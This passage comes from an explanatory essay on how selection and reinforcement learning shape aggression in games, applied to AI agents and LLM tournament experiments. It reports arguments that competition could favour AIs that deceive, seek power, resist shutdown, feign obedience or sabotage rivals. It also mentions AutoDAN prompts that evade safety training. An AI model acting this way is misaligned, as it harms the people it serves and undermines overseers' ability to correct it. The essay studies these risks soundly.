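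Cycling may be the best a population can do. In most of the experiments, Nolfi and Floreano could keep the best coevolved robot fixed and quickly evolve an opponent that beat it. A strategy that did well against many opponents could still lose to a simple one that exploited its particular weakness. If every strategy has such a weakness, there is no equivalent of All-round, and a population does best by switching to whatever beats its current opponents.

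Coevolution did have an advantage in one harder version, with light sensors and an arena full of obstacles. Predators that evolved from scratch against the best coevolved prey failed in eight runs out of ten, catching it less than 15% of the time. Coevolved predators caught the best coevolved prey at least 25% of the time in nine runs out of ten. Early predators in coevolution had faced easier prey, but those that started from scratch against skilled prey caught it so rarely that there were few differences in success for selection to act on. Andersen's Core War populations had a similar difficulty when even a crude attack was too hard to reach by mutation.

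### Keeping old opponents

The most direct remedy for forgetting is to keep testing new players against past opponents. In 1997, Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed a "hall of fame", which saves the best individual of every generation as a test opponent for later generations. They tried it on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe.

Nolfi and Floreano applied the idea to their robots by choosing ten opponents at random from all previous generations instead of using those from the last ten generations. In the version where prey had no camera, performance in the master tournament now rose steadily and came close to the maximum. The robots used the same broad strategies as before but kept and refined them for longer. In direct contests, though, they were only somewhat better than robots evolved without the archive.

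When the prey had cameras, robots evolved without an archive of past champions tended to perform better, though results varied widely between runs. A growing archive weakens the pressure to deal with new tactics, because by generation 100 only about one in ten randomly chosen opponents comes from the last ten generations. An archive helps most where cycling is the main problem, and can hinder progress where the two sides are already driving each other to improve. Past champions also made circular relationships rarer in *Digital Red Queen*, so the benefit isn't limited to robots.

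### Adding new skills without losing old ones

Another remedy is to let networks grow as they evolve. Stanley and Miikkulainen, in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2004), used NEAT, which starts with simple networks and adds neurons and connections. A growing network is more likely to keep its existing abilities because it can build on what already works, whereas a network of fixed size may have to alter the connections behind an old skill to acquire a new one.

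Stanley and Miikkulainen tested this in duels between simulated robots. They let the robots' neural networks grow in 13 runs of 500 generations and prevented growth in 20 others. The growing networks developed significantly more sophisticated strategies. The research group's *NEAT Robot Competitive Coevolution Demo* reports that each newly dominant strategy had significantly more structure than the last, and that the dominant strategies did not beat each other in a circle. The comparison with networks that couldn't grow is more important evidence than the added structure, which could have been a by-product of a long run.

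### Filtering out narrow improvements

Simione and Nolfi tried to remove the specialists that cause cycles. Their method evolves part of one population against part of the other, then tests the results more widely:

1. It selects ten opponents that do well but have different strengths and weaknesses, and the ten robots that do best against them.
2. It evolves these robots for 100 generations against the selected opponents.
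3. It tests the evolved robots against all 80 members of the opposing population.
4. It compares them with the original 80 robots and keeps the best 80 overall.

The predators and prey take turns evolving. A robot that has learned to beat the ten selected opponents but has got worse against the other 70 is likely to be dropped at the last step. Researchers who train neural networks use a similar check when they set aside some data to find out whether a network has only memorised its examples.

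In five runs of 150,000 generations, this method produced lasting progress. When tested against opponents from the end of the run, predators improved until about generation 80,000 and prey until about generation 120,000. A standard method that tested each robot against all 80 current opponents, but didn't filter the results in this way, produced no reliable progress in either species, perhaps because many opponents from the same generation used similar strategies.

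The robots' behaviour also became more complex until about generation 90,000, as measured by how much they changed speed and direction. Some predators learned to reverse suddenly to block repeated escape attempts. Complexity correlated strongly with performance, though some improvements made behaviour simpler.

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* compared a later version of the filter with three kinds of archive. Each method had ten runs and the same total of 75 billion simulated steps. The best predator and prey from each run then competed against all 40 champions of the other species. The table gives their average scores, on the same 0-to-1 scale as before.

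| Method | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| Archive of past champions | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Archive that removes weaker opponents | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Archive shared by ten populations | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Filter without an archive | 0.57 | 0.72 |

All four methods produced global progress in the long run, but only the filter produced it consistently from one phase to the next. With the other three, robots sometimes got worse before improving again. The shared archive did better than the ordinary one, which suggests that the variety of old opponents matters as well as their number.

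Even the best robots produced with the filter had weaknesses. One predator was effective against most opponents, but a prey robot could make it spin harmlessly on the spot by moving back and forth. These results come from a single type of chase, so another contest might give a different ranking. But they show that cycling isn't inevitable, even in a task where simpler methods often produce it.

### Does better fighting mean more fighting?

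All the robots in the chase experiments had to compete. A predator scored only by touching its prey, and touching injured neither of them. Selection could make robots better at capture or escape, but the experiments couldn't show whether they would have chosen a contest over a peaceful alternative. Even a change in how often predators chased would be a poor measure of aggression, because predators that waited were also trying to catch prey.

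The Hawk-Dove game shows why fighting skill and willingness to fight can change separately. If every animal becomes better at fighting by the same amount, each Hawk still wins half its fights against other Hawks. The stable share of Hawks also stays the same, as long as the value of the resource and the harm from injury don't change.

Whether new skills make animals more aggressive depends on how those skills affect injuries. Hawks become rarer as injuries become more severe, so an arms race in weapons can make animals less willing to fight, while an arms race in armour can make them more willing.

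This reasoning assumes that attackers risk injury. Skill can instead increase aggression if it lets attackers kill before the victim can hit back, as stronger attacks did in Bejjani and colleagues' simulation.

To separate the two effects, an experimenter could let robots leave a contest for a small, safe reward and give injured robots fewer offspring. A master tournament could then record how often robots from each generation choose to fight and how often they win. Testing every generation against the same opponents would show whether the robots' willingness to fight had changed or only their opponents had.

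## Does learning by reward lead to the same aggression as selection?

Animals and programs can also become more or less aggressive within one lifetime by repeating actions that were rewarded, which computer scientists call reinforcement learning. This changes only how likely the learner is to choose each action, and nothing dies or gets copied. Even so, one of the simplest learning rules follows the same equation as selection.

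The Cross learning rule needs payoffs between 0 and 1. After each contest, the learner raises the probability of the action it just used by a fraction of the remaining distance to 100%. That fraction is a fixed step size times the payoff. In a Hawk-Dove game with V = 40 and C = 100, the average payoffs of −30, 0, 20 and 40 become 0, 0.43, 0.71 and 1 after rescaling. With a step size of 0.1, a learner that plays Hawk half the time will play it 55% of the time after taking the resource from a Dove.

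Let x be the learner's probability of playing Hawk, and H and D the average payoffs to Hawk and Dove. With probability x it plays Hawk, and x then rises by step × H(1 − x). Otherwise it plays Dove, and x falls by step × Dx. The average change is

step × x(1 − x)(H − D)

In the replicator equation, Hawk's share x grows at x times Hawk's advantage over the average payoff. That advantage is (1 − x)(H − D), so the growth rate is x(1 − x)(H − D), the same as the learner's. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that the learner's path approaches the replicator equation's as the learning steps get smaller. Taylor and Jonker had already suggested that a strategy might spread because individuals switch to it, as well as because its users have more offspring.

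Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that the match holds only over a fixed period. Over longer periods, luck can determine the outcome, because Cross learning strengthens any action that earns more than the minimum, even if the alternative would have earned more. Ianni (2011) notes that such a learner may never settle on the equilibrium action, even when every other action earns less.

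### Two learners divide the roles

Selection in one large population leads to 40% Hawks in this game. Two learners that meet only each other behave differently. Let x and y be their probabilities of playing Hawk. Against an opponent that fights with probability y, Hawk earns 50(0.4 − y) more than Dove, so the replicator equation becomes a pair of equations:

rate of change of x = 50x(1 − x)(0.4 − y)

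rate of change of y = 50y(1 − y)(0.4 − x)

In a single population, aggression becomes less rewarding as it becomes more common. But in these equations, one learner's aggression affects only what the other learns. If the first fights 45% of the time, the second does better by yielding more often. Once the second fights less than 40% of the time, the first does better by fighting more often.

Near the mixed point, let u and w be the amounts by which x and y exceed 0.4. Since x(1 − x) is about 0.24 there, u changes at a rate of −12w and w at a rate of −12u. The sum u + w therefore shrinks at a rate of 12, while the difference u − w grows at the same rate. Two identical learners would approach 40% together, but any difference between them grows until one always fights and the other always yields.

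They then have no fights, and their payoffs average 20, compared with 12 at the mixed point. This resembles an ownership convention, except that the same individual wins every time. Stubbornness is an advantage in such a pair, because a learner that fought more than 40% of the time whatever happened would teach the other to give way.

Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues (2011), in *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning*, simulated such pairs with C equal to twice V, which puts the mixed point at 50% Hawk. Their learners updated after each batch of contests, taking into account what the action they hadn't chosen would have earned. Both started by playing Hawk 10% of the time and moved towards 50% together, until chance differences separated them. Which one became the Hawk was random. Larger batches reduced the role of chance, but the delay before the split grew only with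 the logarithm of the batch size. By contrast, the time a Hawk-Dove mixture survives in a population grows exponentially with the population's size.

The split becomes slower as more learners join. If N learners all meet each other equally often, small differences between them grow at a rate of 12/(N − 1), which is a hundred times slower for 101 learners than for two. In an infinite population, every learner faces the same average opponent. Once the average probability of playing Hawk reaches 40%, Hawk and Dove give the same payoff and learning stops, even if some individuals fight 10% of the time and others 70%. *Adaptive Learning in Large Populations* (2019) reports this pattern for games with a mixed equilibrium. *Reinforcement learning in population games* (Lahkar and Seymour, 2013) uses an equation that tracks the whole distribution of individual probabilities, with the replicator equation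 as a special case.

Garrido-Merchán concludes from the Hawk-Dove game that a training population of self-interested agents will settle at an aggression level of V/C. This is right for the average of a large population, or for many agents that share one set of probabilities. But two agents that learn separately end up as one Hawk and one Dove whenever V is below C.

### Random exploration

Many learners deliberately try actions that look worse, in case their estimates are wrong. In Q-learning, a widely used method, the learner keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff. In the version studied most in this field, a number called the temperature sets how much it explores. At a temperature of 10, the learner chooses an action about 2.7 times as often as one whose estimated payoff is 10 lower. At zero it always picks the action that looks best, and at very high temperatures it chooses almost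 at random.

Karl Tuyls and colleagues derived the corresponding equation in 2003. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, write it in a form that, for a single population with temperature T, becomes

rate of change of x = x(1 − x)[(H − D) − T ln(x/(1 − x))]

The first term in the square brackets comes from the replicator equation, and the second pulls the learner towards using both actions equally. *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* (2023) shows that the whole equation is the replicator equation for a game with altered payoffs. In effect, each action gets a bonus that grows as the learner uses it less often.

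The population settles where the square brackets equal zero. With V = 40, C = 100 and a temperature of 10, that is

50(0.4 − x) = 10 ln(x/(1 − x))

which gives a Hawk share of about 44%. Hawks earn about 2.2 less than Doves at that point, and the bonus for rarity makes up the difference.

Exploration makes the population more aggressive if V/C is below one half and less aggressive if V/C is above one half. In the first case, Hawk and Dove earn the same at x = V/C, but exploration still pulls x up towards one half. When x reaches one half, this pull disappears and Hawk earns less than Dove, so x falls. The population must therefore settle between V/C and one half. The same argument works in reverse when V/C is above one half.

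| Temperature | Hawks when V = 40 | Hawks when V = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 80% |
| 1 | 41% | 78% |
| 10 | 44% | 66% |
| 50 | 48% | 56% |

Exploration also limits how far two separate learners split into Hawk and Dove roles. At a temperature of 10, one learner ends up playing Hawk about 80% of the time and the other about 12%. Both play Hawk in about 9% of their contests, compared with 20% in a population where everyone plays Hawk 44% of the time. Above a temperature of about 12.4, the pair no longer splits. In a group of 11 learners, a temperature of about 1.2 is enough to prevent a split. Realpe-Gomez and colleagues found that forgetting has the same effect. Learners that discounted old results quickly enough stayed near the mixed point, while those that forgot more slowly settled into unequal roles, but not pure Hawk and pure Dove.

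*The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (Hu, Leung and colleagues, 2020) compared equations for large populations with simulations of 1,000 learners, averaged over 100 runs. In a public goods game, where selection would lead everyone to defect, Q-learners defected only about 70% of the time. The game most like Hawk-Dove involved a bar worth visiting only when it isn't crowded. As with fighting in Hawk-Dove, going brings the greatest reward when few others do. Attendance settled near the crowding threshold of 60%. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 20% and later raised it to 50%, the equations still described the learners well.

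The equations are most accurate when learners change slowly. *Continuous Strategy Replicator Dynamics for Multi-Agent Learning* (2009) found that they agreed well with simulations of pairs of Q-learners, but learners that explored less had to learn in smaller steps for the equations to fit. Ordinary Q-learning updates only its estimate for the action just used, so its estimate for a rare action can be long out of date. The equations leave out this delay. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) models these updates and reports temporary cooperation and oscillating behaviour.

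### Why rare actions come back slowly

Policy-gradient methods, which many deep-learning systems use, skip the payoff estimates and apply gradient training directly to the probabilities. In the simplest case, one adjustable number θ sets the probability of playing Hawk through a formula called the softmax, which for two actions is

x = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

A small change in θ changes x by x(1 − x) times as much. The average reward therefore rises with θ at a rate of x(1 − x)(H − D), and the learner moves θ at that rate. Converting this movement back into a change in x brings in the factor a second time:

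rate of change of x = x(1 − x) × x(1 − x)(H − D)

This is the replicator equation's rate multiplied by x(1 − x). If the learner uses an action 1% of the time, this factor is 0.0099, so the action recovers about a hundred times more slowly than under selection. The exact figure depends on the step size and on whether the learner has one adjustable number or one per action; having one per action doubles the speed. In either version, the factor makes learning about 25 times slower at 1% than at 50%, in addition to the slowing already in the replicator equation.

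Suppose a learner plays Hawk 1% of the time, and its opponents then all become Doves, so that Hawk earns 20 more than Dove. Under the replicator equation, its Hawk probability would reach 50% in 0.23 units of time. A policy-gradient learner with the same step size and one adjustable parameter would take 5.4 units. This slower learning doesn't change the equilibrium, so a large population still settles at 40% Hawks. But it makes early habits last longer, and a learner that fights 99% of the time is just as slow to learn to yield.

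*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) proposed a one-line correction to the program. The learner stores a number for each action, which is used to compute the action's probability. The corrected method changes that number by the difference between the action's payoff and the average payoff, without multiplying by how often the learner uses the action. For a simple list of actions, this gives the replicator equation in discrete steps.

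Hennes and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a guessing game in which the opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. When they added a useless third action, the policy-gradient learner's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game. The shortfall was constant for a method equivalent to theirs. They then trained small neural networks on three card games and reversed the rewards partway through. In all three games, the corrected method approached equilibrium faster and ended closer to it.

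The correction makes updates noisier than those of the ordinary policy gradient. A learner usually sees only the result of the action it took, so the corrected method has to give extra weight to each result from a rare action. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) point this out in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* and propose a compromise between the two methods.

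### Large steps, memory and networks

Selection and learning can also differ even when they share the same equation, because the equation describes only very small steps. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2025) compares selection, imitation and a learning method called exponential weights, which all follow the replicator equation as the steps become very small. With larger steps, they can behave very differently, even in symmetric games with two players and two actions.

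Suppose, for example, that everyone in a large population plays Hawk-Dove and learns using exponential weights. Each learner adds up what each action would have earned so far, and increasingly favours the one with the higher total. If the Hawk share is slightly away from 40%, each round multiplies the gap by 1 − 12 × step size. With a step size of 0.2 the multiplier is −1.4, so the population overshoots by more each time until it alternates between about 69% and 11% Hawks. The average is still 40%, but about a quarter of contests are fights, compared with 16% at a steady 40%, because fights are so common in the rounds with more Hawks.

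Selection with separate generations doesn't overshoot the equilibrium in this game. Two Hawks average −30 and fitness can't be negative, so everyone needs at least 30 units of fitness from other sources. With that baseline, the gap between the Hawk share and its equilibrium shrinks by at most 29% per generation. Large learning steps can overshoot, so they can produce more violence than selection with the same payoffs.

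A single Hawk share is less informative when learners have memory or use deep networks. A learner that remembers its opponent's last move needs a separate probability of playing Hawk for each move it might remember, so it could learn to behave like Retaliator. In a deep network, the same weights affect behaviour in many situations, so learning to run from large opponents may also change how the network responds to small ones. The equations for separate probabilities leave out this effect. *Coevolutionary Neural Population Models* (2018) uses Hawk-Dove to test whether a neural model trained by gradient descent can reproduce the replicator equation's path, but the model represents a population, not an individual fighter.

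Scores can also be misleading when opponents keep learning, as they were for evolved robots. Garrido-Merchán simulated two learners that played Rock-Paper-Scissors with exponential weights. After 2,000 rounds, one had cut its use of Rock from 40% to 14%, and both were moving away from the equilibrium. Yet a plot of either learner's win rate would have looked almost flat, as if learning had finished.

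### Whose losses count?

The learners in these models respond only to their own rewards. They may harm an opponent to gain reward, but they have no reason to give up reward just to leave the opponent worse off. Selection in a small population can favour that sacrifice, because it acts on relative payoff. In the earlier example with strategies A and B, selection in a population of two favours B. Two learners would both choose A, which gives a higher payoff whatever the other does, and receive 4 each.

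If the reward were the learner's own payoff minus its rival's, B would get 2 − 1 = 1 against A, and A would get −1 against B. Two learners making the same choice would each get a reward of zero. Both learners would then choose B, and each would receive a payoff of zero.

The same change removes the peaceful division of roles in Hawk-Dove. If the reward is a learner's own payoff minus a fraction k of its rival's, fighting a Hawk brings a reward of −30 + 30k and yielding to it brings −40k, so fighting is better when k is above 3/7 (about 0.43). Both learners then always fight, and their average payoff is −30. Below that threshold, one of the two still yields. Morgan and Steiglitz's model of selection on individual meetings has the same threshold.

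Designers can introduce this kind of comparison unintentionally by using scores that add up to a fixed total, as in the Core War duels.

Designers can also introduce comparison between learners when they choose which ones to keep. Suppose they train many pairs, rewarding each learner with its own payoff, and then copy the higher scorer from each pair. If one learner in each pair has become a Hawk and the other a Dove, the Hawk averages 40 and the Dove 0, so every copy starts as a Hawk. When two copies meet, they average −30 each until one learns to yield, which would take a long time for policy-gradient learners that almost always fight.

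## What would selection among AI agents favour?

Gradient training adjusts one network at a time, but people and programs also copy some AI systems and discard others. When they do, the theory of selection may also apply to AI.

### Where selection acts on AI

Evolutionary search is the clearest case of selection. In *Digital Red Queen*, a language model altered programs and the computer kept the higher scorers. Researchers also evolve prompts, the written instructions given to a language model. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) mentions PromptBreeder and EvoPrompt, which search for prompts that do well at a given task, and AutoDAN, which evolves prompts that get round a model's safety training.

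Population-based training combines selection with gradient training. Many networks learn at the same time, and the algorithm occasionally replaces weaker ones with slightly altered copies of stronger ones. In work published in 2019, DeepMind trained 30 agents this way to play Capture the Flag in a video game.

Agents can also learn from each other. In an experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, 2024), new agents wrote their strategies after getting advice from the survivors of the previous generation.

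Developers replace old models with new ones, as Anthropic did when Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Users switch to whichever model works better for them.

| Process | What gets copied | What decides survival |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | Programs or prompts | A score chosen by the researcher |
| Population-based training | Network weights and training settings | Performance compared with the other networks |
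| Agents advising newcomers | Advice about strategy | Payoffs in the game |
| Developers replacing models | Training methods, data and designs | Test results, sales and regulation |
| Users switching | A choice of model and prompt | Price and how well it seems to work |

Pilgrim and colleagues simulated selection by a market. Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 but with different prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic question and earned 100 units of currency. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for a wrong answer. In the other, they paid no fines but were charged 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they produced. Agents with a negative balance went bankrupt and disappeared. A language model then rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents to create a replacement. The agents never learned the market's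 rules or their own results.

At first, agents in both markets answered 37% of questions correctly and used about 310 tokens. The average agent lost over 200 units a round, so its starting balance of 1,000 would last about five rounds. By the final round, accuracy had risen to 94% in the market with fines and fallen to 10% in the market that charged for tokens. One evolved prompt in the second market began "You are a silent calculator". When the researchers removed agents at random instead, accuracy rose to 67%, so the rewriting alone doesn't explain the fall to 10%.

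Accuracy fell in the second market because working out the right answer takes tokens, not because the market rewarded wrong answers. Aggression could also rise or fall as a side effect if it is linked to something the market rewards. The experiment couldn't test this, because the agents had no way to affect each other directly.

### Hendrycks's argument for selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will produce AI agents that act against human interests. He expects companies and armed forces to hand over more and more decisions to AI, because those that don't will lose to rivals that do. He also expects them to give their agents different goals and constraints, and to copy the agents that bring the best results.

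In Hendrycks's example, one company tells its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent may seldom break the law, but it can do everything the first can and more, so on average it does better. Hendrycks expects the same logic to favour agents that deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off. He argues that even if some developers build altruistic AI, less altruistic agents from other developers will outcompete it. AI generations could also be very short, which would leave people little time to respond.

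Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, define selfish traits broadly, as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI is selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. A selfish AI need not attack anyone or want to do harm. Even if Hendrycks is right that selection favours selfish AIs, it doesn't follow that selection would favour aggression between agents.

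### Could AI be domesticated?

Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions for selection, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. As long as people decide which AI systems to copy, selection could favour the same traits in AI.

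Boudry and Friederich argue that the result of domestication depends on what the breeders want, so domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe. Some breeders wanted fighting dogs, and an army might select the deadliest AI. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves without human control and competing for resources.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that commercial competition need not favour dangerous products. Airlines compete intensely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid unsafe airlines and governments regulate the industry. They concede that AI may be harder to regulate, since it has so many uses and even its developers don't fully understand how it works.

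A selfish AI might pretend to be obedient to survive selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the AI is already selfish, when the argument was supposed to explain how it became selfish. For selection to produce selfishness, the trait would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' markets meet Lewontin's conditions, since their prompts vary, affect their survival and pass to their successors in altered form. But bacteria that grow in plentiful broth without harming each other also meet these conditions, so they can't settle the dispute. Hendrycks also has to show that agents that disregard human interests will leave more copies, which depends on who does the copying and what they reward.

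Domestication works only on traits that breeders can detect. A market that charged by the token, and in which nobody checked the answers, produced a calculator that was wrong 90% of the time, though no customer would want one. Customers also have less reason to reject an agent that harms someone else, so domestication is more likely to protect an agent's owner than the owner's rivals. Airline passengers strongly want to avoid crashes, but a company may be pleased if its agent quietly sabotages a competitor.

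The debate continued in 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, where Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned about "evolvable AI", and Boudry replied that AI was domesticated, not feral.

### Four routes to spiteful AI

An agent could also come to value harm for its own sake. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) calls an agent spiteful if, at least in some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. This is a spiteful preference, not evolutionary spite, and it includes a desire for revenge. Such an agent would be more willing to enter a destructive conflict, because it would count the other side's losses as a gain. The organisation describes four ways that training or selection could produce spite:

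- **Commitment.** If others believe that an agent will accept heavy losses in a conflict, they may give in to its demands. The openly spiteful person in the fishing example gains in this way.
- **Proxy for reward.** If only the highest-scoring agent survives, lowering the others' scores improves its chances. An agent may then learn to value the harm itself.
- **Imitation of people.** People sometimes retaliate when it brings them no benefit, and an AI trained to copy them may learn to do the same.
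- **Faulty generalisation.** An agent may apply what it learned in training too widely. Suppose agents cooperate throughout training because each would punish a single betrayal forever. No one ever betrays anyone, so training never reveals that the punishment is too harsh.

The last example resembles the loners that would punish cooperators when there are none around. Selection doesn't act against a punishment that never happens.

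The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that developers could select agents on absolute rather than relative performance and give them some reward for benefiting others. Developers could also replace zero-sum contests with other tasks that teach the same skills, and avoid games like Hawk-Dove, where one player's aggression makes it better for the other to yield. They could also remove vengeful behaviour from the human examples that AI learns from.

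Suppose two agents would each score 60, but one can sabotage the other, which would reduce its own score to 55 and the other's to 40. If the developer keeps only the higher scorer, the saboteur survives. If the developer instead keeps every agent that scores above 50, sabotage brings no advantage, because both agents would have survived without it. Measuring absolute scores doesn't remove the advantage if the developer then keeps only the top ten agents, because they are still competing on rank.

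Developers may want agents to punish others sometimes, to deter bad behaviour, and the Center on Long-Term Risk says it still needs good tests to distinguish this from spite. It also worries that less spiteful agents might be easier to exploit, since opponents who expect little resistance may offer worse deals. It expects this effect to be small, partly because opponents may not know how spiteful an agent is.

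Hidden spite can't make opponents back down, so spite can serve as a commitment only if opponents can recognise it. In that case, removing it may invite exploitation. Otherwise, both the deterrent effect of spite and the risk of exploitation from removing it should be weak. Relative scoring could reward spite whether or not opponents can recognise it.

### Evolving strategies written by language models

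Several experiments have applied evolutionary models to agents based on language models. Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a game in which they could donate to one another for ten generations, with the more successful half surviving each generation. Pilgrim and colleagues report that donations increased with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased with GPT-4o. Changes introduced when new agents wrote their strategies, rather than selection, might explain some of this.

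Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a Prisoner's Dilemma of 1,000 rounds. Aggressive here means readier to defect, since the game has no way to attack. GPT-4o then turned the strategies into programs. In populations of 12, every agent played every other. The simulation then copied one agent, chosen with probability proportional to its total payoff, and the copy replaced an agent chosen at random. These steps repeated until all the agents had the same attitude.

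These are the average payoffs per round for GPT-4o's strategies, using the simplest prompt:

| Payoff to | against Aggressive | against Cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| Cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 |

An aggressive agent earns more than a cooperative opponent, but less than a cooperative agent earns against another cooperative agent. In a population with one agent of each type, selection would favour aggression, because the aggressive agent earns 2.09 and the cooperative one earns 1.55. With one aggressive agent and two cooperative ones, each cooperative agent averages about 2.28, so aggression is at a disadvantage. In a large population of these two types, aggressive agents do better only if they make up more than about 78%.

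When each attitude started with four agents, the aggressive one took over in 4–19% of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 33% expected by chance. When each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, it took over in 15–37% of runs. Willis and colleagues suggest that such mistakes help aggressive agents because an opponent can't tell whether a defection was deliberate and so has less reason to retaliate.

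*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the test with four later models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found similar results. Aggressive strategies took over in 2–27% of runs from an equal start, and random mistakes made takeovers more common for every combination of model and prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6's strategies behaved much like its predecessor's, with aggressive takeovers in 2% of runs compared with 4%. Heredity requires such a resemblance between generations, but OpenAI's newer model differed more from its predecessor, with takeovers in 2% of runs compared with 14% for GPT-4o.

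Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its strategies often made the aggressive ones more successful. When eight of the 12 agents were aggressive at the start, the aggressive agents took over in 12% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6's original strategies and in 59% with the rewritten ones, which is still below the 67% expected by chance.

*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested models from four Chinese companies. A single model translated all their strategies into code, so that differences in programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. With the simplest prompt, aggressive takeovers ranged from 1% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Across all prompts, the highest rate from an equal start was 23%.

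This is consistent evidence that selection does not favour aggression in long games where opponents can respond. But selection could act only on three attitudes the researchers had specified, and no new strategies appeared during a run.

The result can reverse when games are short. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) let older models from Google and OpenAI choose each move themselves, in a population of 24 that also included ten well-known strategies such as Tit-for-Tat. A strategy gained or lost agents depending on how its average score compared with the others'. When each round had a 10% chance of being the last, both models survived. When the chance was 75%, a match lasted only 1.3 rounds on average, so opponents could seldom retaliate. Google's model cooperated in only 2% of its moves under these conditions and grew from two agents to 16,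 while OpenAI's cooperated in 96% and died out. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, but the direction of the result fits the theory.

### When users copy each other

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each choose one of three models as an assistant and tell it to be selfish or to act for the collective good. The assistants then play games in groups, using strategies the models wrote in advance. Each user compares payoffs with a random peer and is somewhat more likely to copy that peer's choices if the peer did better.

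The researchers tried three games: a public goods game, a game in which at least half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster, and a game of harvesting a shared resource that regrows. The table shows the outcome after 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest possible combined payoff and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
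|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Selfishness did better when more assistants played in each game. This is compatible with the finding that small populations favour harm, because only the group size changed, and users always had 511 potential rivals to copy. In the public goods game, contributions double and the group shares them equally, so a contribution of 1 returns 0.5 to the contributor in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of collective assistants, whose users then do well and get copied.

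These assistants were selfish in that they withheld contributions or took too much. They couldn't fight or punish each other, so the experiment shows how imitation can damage a shared resource but not whether it would spread attacks.

### Which conditions have researchers tested in AI?

| Condition | What theory predicts | Evidence from AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Small pool of rivals | More harm to rivals | No experiment has varied the size of the pool, but Willis and colleagues' 2025 payoffs imply that aggression would win in a pool of two |
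| Survival by rank | More harm, especially when selection compares opponents after each meeting | *Digital Red Queen* rewarded outliving rivals, but did not test a different scoring rule |
| Cheap retreat | Less escalation | None, because agents in the experiments with language models couldn't leave a game |
| Retaliation | Less aggression if opponents meet repeatedly and can identify an attack | Several experiments, in which aggression did better with short matches or random mistakes |
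| Visible preferences | More spite where aggression makes others yield, and more generosity where effort encourages effort | None, because agents could see only each other's moves, or how many had cooperated |

The evidence is strongest for retaliation, because researchers have varied both the length of games and the rate of mistakes. Retaliation would protect real agents only if they could tell which agent had harmed them and expected to meet that agent again. Agents that are anonymous or easy to replace may satisfy neither condition.

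How developers compare agents could matter as much as how many they compare. Among the GPT-4o strategies in the table of payoffs, an aggressive agent always earns more than a cooperative opponent. If the lower scorer in each match tended to copy its opponent, as in Morgan and Steiglitz's model, aggression could spread through a population of any size until every agent earned 1.81 instead of 3. Choosing agents by their average score over many opponents would favour cooperation from most starting points.

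Ranking can also remove the advantage of retreating with little loss. If a developer always deletes the lowest-ranked agents, an agent that retreats and finishes last is deleted anyway. As in Grafen's desperado effect, a risky attack might then leave more copies of the agent than retreating would, even if the attack usually fails.
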